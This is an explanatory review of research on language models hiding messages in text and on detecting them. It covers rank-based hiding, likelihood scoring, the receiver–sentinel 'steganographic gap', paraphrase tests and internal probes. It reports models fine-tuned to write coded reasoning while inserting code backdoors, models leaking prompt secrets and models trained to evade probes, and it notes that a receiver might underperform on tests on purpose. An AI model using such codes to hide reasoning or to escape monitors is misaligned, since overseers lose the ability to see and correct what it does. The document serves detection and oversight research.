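A text can have a hidden message encoded in every token without its total probability standing out. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes Calgacus, a method that replaces each token of a secret text with one token of an innocent-looking text. The program uses a language model to record the rank of each secret token given the words before it. It then gives the model a secret prompt and generates a new text whose tokens have the same ranks.

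In one example, the secret begins "The current government has repeatedly failed". Under Llama 3 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, those tokens have ranks 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. After a prompt about roast boar, tokens with the same ranks form "How lovely served with sweet roasted". The receiver uses the prompt to recover the ranks, then rebuilds the secret from them.

To test whether the results were plausible, Norelli and Bronstein used 1,000 Reddit posts and comments that were newer than Llama 3, each cut to 85 tokens. They chose three as secrets: one with average probability, one two standard deviations above the average, and one two standard deviations below. They hid each secret in 100 texts using different prompts, then scored everything with Llama 3 8B, the model that had written the stego texts.

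The total probabilities of the stego texts fell within the range of the real posts, while those of random characters and random English words fell outside it. A threshold low enough to pass every real post would also pass the stego texts. The generator itself did the scoring, so this failure was not caused by using a small reference model. Reddit posts vary so much in topic and style that a threshold on total probability has to allow a lot of unusual text.

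However, the stego texts were on average less probable than the secrets they hid. Norelli and Bronstein found the same gap with Phi-3, a different model with 3.8 billion parameters. Someone who has the original and its stego texts can therefore usually identify the original by choosing the most probable text, but a warden who sees only the stego text cannot make this comparison.

Scores within the normal range can still contain evidence of hidden messages. Suppose stego texts from one source averaged one standard deviation below real posts, with the same spread. The AUC would be 0.76, but a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch only about 9% of single texts. Pooling 13 independent texts would raise the detection rate to 90% at the same false positive rate. Norelli and Bronstein give no detection rates, and all their stego texts came from three secrets, so these figures only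 illustrate what is possible when the scores overlap.

### Why the stego texts were less probable

Calgacus preserves the rank of each token but not its probability. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%, but a stego text will contain "Caesar" there only if the next secret token has rank 1. In a 1,300-token magazine article that Norelli and Bronstein analysed, only about 40% of the tokens had rank 1. In the stego text, rank-1 tokens often fall where many words would fit and even the top choice has a fairly low probability, so they don't make up for the improbable words elsewhere.

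A detector could look for this directly by checking how often a text departs from the model's most likely token where that token is almost certain. If ordinary text contains the most likely token at 95% of such positions and stego text at 40%, each position provides about 1.65 bits of evidence on average. Ten positions would give odds of more than 90,000 to one. The warden wouldn't need the exact generator if a smaller model gave "Caesar" an equally high probability, which may be why Phi-3 showed the same gap.

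Ghantous and Mantzaris (2026), in *CARTS*, analyse other aspects of the method's security, such as how hard it is to find the secret prompt. They leave detection aside, saying it reduces to whether language-model text can be made indistinguishable from ordinary text, and expect detection to become harder as models improve. They overlook the mismatch in ranks. Even a perfect model of English would give "Caesar" a probability close to 1, and the method would still choose another word whenever the secret's next rank was not 1.

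The quality of the stego text also depends on the secret and the prompt. Hiding random letters and digits produced gibberish, as did hiding a sonnet written in Romanesco, a dialect that Llama 3 models poorly. In *Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography*, Stinebrickner, Mantzaris and Ghantous ran 2,600 trials with secrets of 10 to 500 tokens. The length at which the method broke down ranged from 20 to 450 tokens, depending only on which of ten prompt scenarios they used. The plausible scores at 85 tokens may therefore not hold for other prompts or lengths.

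### How much smaller models disagree with larger ones

Fleshman's work on STEALTH measures the gap between models more directly. STEALTH assigns every token in the vocabulary a random waiting time, makes it shorter for more probable tokens, and writes the token with the shortest time. If two models use the same random numbers and the same preceding text, they can produce different tokens only because their probabilities differ.

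Fleshman measured how often this happened when the sender and receiver used different models. The columns show the share of tokens on which the two models disagreed. The figures for other model families cover only text that both models tokenized the same way.

| Sender's model | Same model | Same model compressed to 4 bits | Smaller model of the same family | Similar-sized models of other families |
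|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.0% | 10.2% | 23.5% (3B) | 35.6–36.6% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.9% | 8.4% | 31.5% (2B) | 35.5–37.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.2% | 12.1% | 36.9% (1.5B) | 34.2–36.0% |

The smaller models disagreed with their larger relatives on 24% to 37% of tokens. Similar-sized models from other families disagreed at least as often in the Llama and Gemma comparisons, and almost as often in the Qwen comparison. A reference model of the same size as the generator therefore won't necessarily match its probabilities. If the generator's weights are public, a warden with limited hardware would get much closer to those probabilities by running a compressed copy of the generator than by running a smaller model.

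The disagreement rate also limits the total variation distance D between the two models' next-token distributions. If f is the disagreement rate, then on average

$$\frac{f}{2-f}\;\le\;D\;\le\;f$$

The lower limit comes from a bound that Fleshman cites, and the upper limit holds because no way of sharing random numbers can make two distributions agree more than 1 − D of the time. The average distance was therefore 13% to 24% for the Llama pair, 19% to 32% for Gemma and 23% to 37% for Qwen. A small model's ordinary errors can be as large as the change that a crude hiding method makes, since the equal-length code in the pond example is at a distance of 25% from ordinary sampling.

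STEALTH's output follows the sender's distribution, so the models would disagree about equally often on ordinary text, and the disagreement rate is therefore not a detection rate. A warden can also allow for many of a reference model's errors when setting the threshold, and the overall disagreement rate doesn't measure how many of the remaining errors would hide a payload.

### The missing experiment

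None of these studies shows how detection changes with the reference model's size or calibration. Dimgba and Williams combined the scores of two small models, while Norelli and Bronstein used the generator and one smaller model from another family. Yan and Murawaki varied both the generators and the classifiers, but their embedding preserved the generator's distribution, so it left no known trace for a better reference model to find.

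Research on detecting machine-written text suggests that size alone would be a poor guide to choosing a reference model. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compares many pairs of generating and scoring models. Scores usually separated human and machine text best when the generator also scored the text. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026), replacing a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model with its instruction-tuned version of the same size raised the performance of plain log-likelihood from 66.4% to 77.5%. This may be because the tuned version was closer to the chat models people use to generate text. The gain may not carry over to detecting hidden messages.

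In the missing experiment, researchers would hide one payload with one method in an open generator's output, then score the same cover and stego texts with reference models of increasing size, up to the generator itself. They would also measure each reference model's calibration on the generator's ordinary output and group the detection results by calibration. To separate the effect of size from that of calibration, they would need several models of similar size but different calibration.

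They would also have to measure calibration in context, particularly where the generator is almost certain of the next token, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still make the errors that matter, as in the meeting-email example. If miscalibration hides payloads, then among models of the same size, those with larger errors at these positions should detect fewer payloads. If detection depends mostly on how much text the payload changes, as the synonym results suggest, even the generator's own score should miss most short messages in single texts.

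## Detection without a model of normal text, 2026

A likelihood test needs ordinary text for comparison, but Anwar and colleagues pointed out that a warden can't identify harmless samples of a suspect model's reasoning without already knowing which ones contain hidden messages. Odd wording is also inconclusive. OpenAI's o3 model has used strange words in its reasoning, which could be a code or a harmless by-product of training.

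Anwar and colleagues suggest detecting a hidden message by its effect on readers instead of by how the text reads. A sender hides a message so that someone can use it. The warden in Simmons's prisoners' problem could show the same letter to the accomplice and to an equally clever stranger, then test what each had learned about the escape. If the accomplice learned more, the letter probably contained something that only he could read.

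### The steganographic gap

The test needs a task with known answers and two agents. The receiver may know the code. The comparison agent, called the sentinel, is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't. Each agent does the task with and without the suspect text. If U is an agent's score, the steganographic gap is how much more the text helps the receiver than the sentinel:

$$\text{gap}=\left(U_{\text{rec}}^{\text{with}}-U_{\text{rec}}^{\text{without}}\right)-\left(U_{\text{sen}}^{\text{with}}-U_{\text{sen}}^{\text{without}}\right)$$

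Suppose both agents get 50% of a set of yes-or-no questions right without the text. With it, the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 60%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing this by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel's gain is three quarters smaller than the receiver's. If both agents reached 90%, the gap would be zero, however strange the text looked.

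The gap depends on how useful the payload is, not how large it is. A single bit that means "approve" or "reject" can produce a large gap, although it gives a likelihood test very little evidence. In principle, the gap can also reveal distribution-preserving embedding, which text-only tests can't detect. But the warden has to be able to run the receiver with any key it uses. The warden can do this when checking whether a model is leaving coded notes for itself in its reasoning, but not when a spy posts messages for an unknown reader.

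Small gaps also take many questions to confirm. If the accuracies are near 50% and the answers are independent, detecting a 5-point gap 90% of the time at a 1% false positive rate takes about 5,200 questions in each of the four conditions.

### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they planted. In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-14B generated reasoning for grade-school maths problems. The receiver was given the original reasoning, while the sentinel, a copy of the same model, was given a version with the numbers spelled out and some words encoded with Rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

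The reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy from about 32% to 91%, and helped the sentinel about as much when no words were scrambled. With half the words scrambled, the sentinel reached 67%, a gap of 24 points below the receiver. With all of them scrambled, the reasoning didn't help the sentinel, and the gap was 59 points. Because the receiver read plain text, the experiment shows that the gap grows as the sentinel's text becomes less legible, but not that the gap can reveal a code that a model invented.

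Another experiment trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen models to keep track of coin flips. One model reasoned normally. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third also used "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The third model's reasoning improved its own accuracy by 52 points, the Sun-and-Moon model's by 37 and the ordinary model's by about 4. The gap was 15 points with the Sun-and-Moon model as the sentinel and about 48 with the ordinary model. In a related test, untrained sentinels that had to reason for longer worked out the codewords more often, which narrowed the gap.

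The most realistic code was a cipher that replaced pairs of letters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in this cipher while it solved programming problems and inserted a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a secret input would trigger. The task was to read the reasoning and name the secret input.

| Training examples | Receiver's gain (points) | Gap with GPT-4.1 as sentinel | Gap with GPT-5 as sentinel | Normalised gap with GPT-5 |
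|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48 | −5 | 15 | 0.32 |
| 3,000 | 81 | 8 | 39 | 0.48 |
| 4,000 | 89 | 7 | 44 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 87 | 9 | 56 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 24 | 5 | 24 | 1.00 |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the gap grows steadily with training, but only the normalised gap does, and not for every sentinel. In accuracy points, the gap with GPT-5 fell by more than half at 6,000 examples, because the reasoning helped the receiver much less. GPT-5 also often returned an empty reply when given the cipher, although the ordinary GPT-4.1 could read most of the same reasoning, so part of GPT-5's gap reflects a refusal to do the task.

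In the last set of experiments, a model summarised loan applications and then decided each one from its summary alone. Each summary contained one hidden bit, the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision. The researchers tried six codes, including capital letters in headings, "employment" instead of "job", and a favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts. The receiver was always right and the sentinel was right 48% to 74% of the time, a gap of 27 to 52 points. An applicant's finances alone predicted the decision about 70% of the time.

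A mismatch in writing style inflated the largest gap. The sentinel was trained on summaries in a different style, and it defaulted to approving loans when the headings carried the code. After it rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would cut the gap from 52 points to 35. The researchers had trained the sentinel on 1,500 summaries known to contain no code, although the method is meant to work without such text.

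A code that any capable model can read produces no gap. In a separate loan experiment, a model learned to signal the decision through a positive or negative tone. The untrained version predicted the decision from the summary equally well, with 88% accuracy. A person might overlook such a signal, but the gap measures only what is hidden from the chosen sentinel.

Anthropic uses another test that needs no sample of harmless reasoning. It has a model paraphrase the suspect reasoning, trains one copy of a base model on the original and another on the paraphrase, and compares their performance. If the copy trained on the paraphrase performs worse, that suggests the original contained a useful code. Anwar and colleagues checked the paraphrasing step with their six loan codes. A light paraphrase fully removed only one code. An aggressive paraphrase left the receiver 95% to 100% accurate on the two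 codes that relied on meaning, and damaged relevant facts in 16% of the summaries. The test could therefore miss a code that survives paraphrasing, or give a false positive when the paraphrase loses facts.

### The task has to depend on the payload

The gap can be near zero for one task and large for another on the same text. When the researchers scrambled every word of the maths reasoning but left the digits alone, the gap for predicting the answer was under one point, because the sentinel could still follow the numbers. Some of the texts also contained sentences the researchers had added, saying that the model knew it was being evaluated, and the gap for detecting those sentences was 45 points.

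A warden who tests only a receiver's maths answers would miss a password hidden in the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of tasks, some payload affects none of them but would matter for another task. The test can also miss a payload that becomes useful only later, or only when combined with information outside the test. A receiver that recognises the test might also perform badly on purpose. Testing more tasks helps, because a payload must then be irrelevant to all of them to escape detection.

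### Why the two agents need equal ability

A gap is evidence of a hidden message only if the open content of the text would help both agents equally. Anwar and colleagues prove that a weaker sentinel can produce a gap even when nothing is hidden. In their example, the text is a noisy reading of the right answer, which tends to be higher when the answer is yes. The receiver answers yes to high readings and is right 69% of the time. The sentinel can't use the reading, so it always gives the same answer and is right half the time, which leaves a gap of 19 points.

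A warden who trusts only a smaller model could mistake honest reasoning for a hidden message. Suppose an honest proof improves a large model's accuracy by 30 points but a small model's by only 10, because the small model can't follow it. The 20-point gap would look like a code. The further the large model's reasoning exceeds the small model's ability, the more suspicious its honest work would seem.

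The error can also hide a payload. When the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter sentinel for Qwen2.5-14B's plain maths reasoning, the sentinel gained 78 points and the receiver 59, because the weaker model had more room to improve when given the solution. The gap was −19 points and became positive only when about 30% of the words were scrambled. With nothing hidden, the same two models had a gap of −5 points on harder multiple-choice questions and +2 on coin flips. A warden could measure this bias for each task and subtract it, but would need text known to contain no payload.

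Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with the strongest sentinel, a hidden message becomes a more likely explanation. This comparison is hardest for the most capable models, because there may be no trusted model of equal ability.

Models can also differ greatly in how well they read a particular code. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, had three models hide messages in 7,200 answers and then try to recover them. A program found 168 messages that the models had missed. In 158 of the texts, odd and even word lengths stood for the bits of the message. Given these texts and the same encoding rule, which mentioned binary code but not word lengths, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of these texts.

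A model that fails to recover a message may still be able to read it with better prompting. On 72 texts with various codes, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered five messages at first and 57 after Tailor and colleagues explained how to extract the symbols. Poor prompting may therefore make the gap too small to reveal a payload if it understates what the receiver can do, or large enough to suggest one that isn't there if it understates what the sentinel can do.

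### Reading the payload inside the model

A warden who has the suspect model can look for a payload in its internal vectors. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied models fine-tuned to leak secrets from their prompts. The encoding assigns half the vocabulary to 0 and the other half to 1. When the prompt contains a four-letter secret, the model writes a fluent answer in which 32 tokens encode the secret's 32 bits.

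Westphal and colleagues argue that perplexity and KL divergence can't identify such a model, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's output. Most of their models stayed within the range they consider typical of heavy fine-tuning. They also calculate that a model could carry 10 bits per token with a divergence of 0.038 bits, but that divergence is too low. Ten bits require 1,024 groups of tokens, and the calculation assumes that the required token is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 30%. Only one group can contain the second choice. If each of the other 1,022 groups has one token and they share the remaining 20% of the probability equally, the same formula gives about 1.8 bits.

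The researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts with known secrets and recorded its internal vectors as it answered. They trained linear predictors, called probes, on 800 of the answers and tested them on the other 200. Some probes predicted the bits of the code, which requires knowing the code, while others predicted a numerical representation of the secret's letters, which can be done without knowing the code.

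At the final layer, the bit probes were 95% to 100% accurate for most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% for the originals. When the training also included ordinary instruction-following examples, accuracy was at least 96% in 15 of 16 models. The letter probes did better on all 16 than on the original models. In one Llama model, the similarity between the predicted and true letters rose from 0.18 to 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match.

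The probes could find traces of a secret even when the researchers had masked the bits so that decoding them required already knowing the secret. The letter probes distinguished the fine-tuned models from the originals, except for Ministral models with all their weights retrained. The bit probes did so in only three of eight cases. The comparison with the original model is essential because the secret is in the prompt, so a model that wasn't trained to hide messages may represent it too.

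Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, turned the letter probes into a yes-or-no test, with thresholds based on a 5% false positive rate for the original model. They tested five leaking models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A linear probe and a small neural network each caught four, and between them they caught all five. Models trained against the probes escaped both, but all five were detected again when the test prompts followed a fixed template that left less freedom in wording.

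Catching all five models is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 48%. The 5% false positive rate is for the unmodified model. Harmless fine-tuning that made a model attend more to names or codes in its prompt might also raise the probes' scores, so a warden would need to test harmlessly fine-tuned models too.

### Comparing the three approaches

Probes need the model's internal vectors, which companies that sell access through an interface normally don't provide. They test a model, whereas likelihood scoring and the steganographic gap can be used to test a collection of texts. Probes also look for information that the model takes from its prompt, but a sender who runs an unmodified model and hides a payload through the choice of random numbers, as in STEALTH, never has to put the secret in the prompt.

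| Method | What the warden needs | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | The text, a reference model and ordinary text from the source | Payloads that change how probable the text is | Misses distribution-preserving embedding and changes that the reference model scores alike; flags unusual innocent text |
| Steganographic gap | The text, a receiver to run, an equally able sentinel and a task with known answers | Hidden information that helps the receiver with the task, even in statistically normal text | Misses payloads that don't affect the task; flags honest text that the sentinel can't follow |
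| Internal probes | The model's internal vectors, the original model and prompts with known secrets | Models trained to pass secrets from their prompts into their text | Misses payloads added outside the model and some models trained against probes; may flag harmless fine-tuning |

Anwar and colleagues suggest screening texts with quick statistical tests and measuring the gap where a more careful check is needed. This saves computation, but it misses any payload in a text that passes the screen. To catch distribution-preserving embedding, the warden would also have to measure the gap on texts that look normal, for instance on a random sample.
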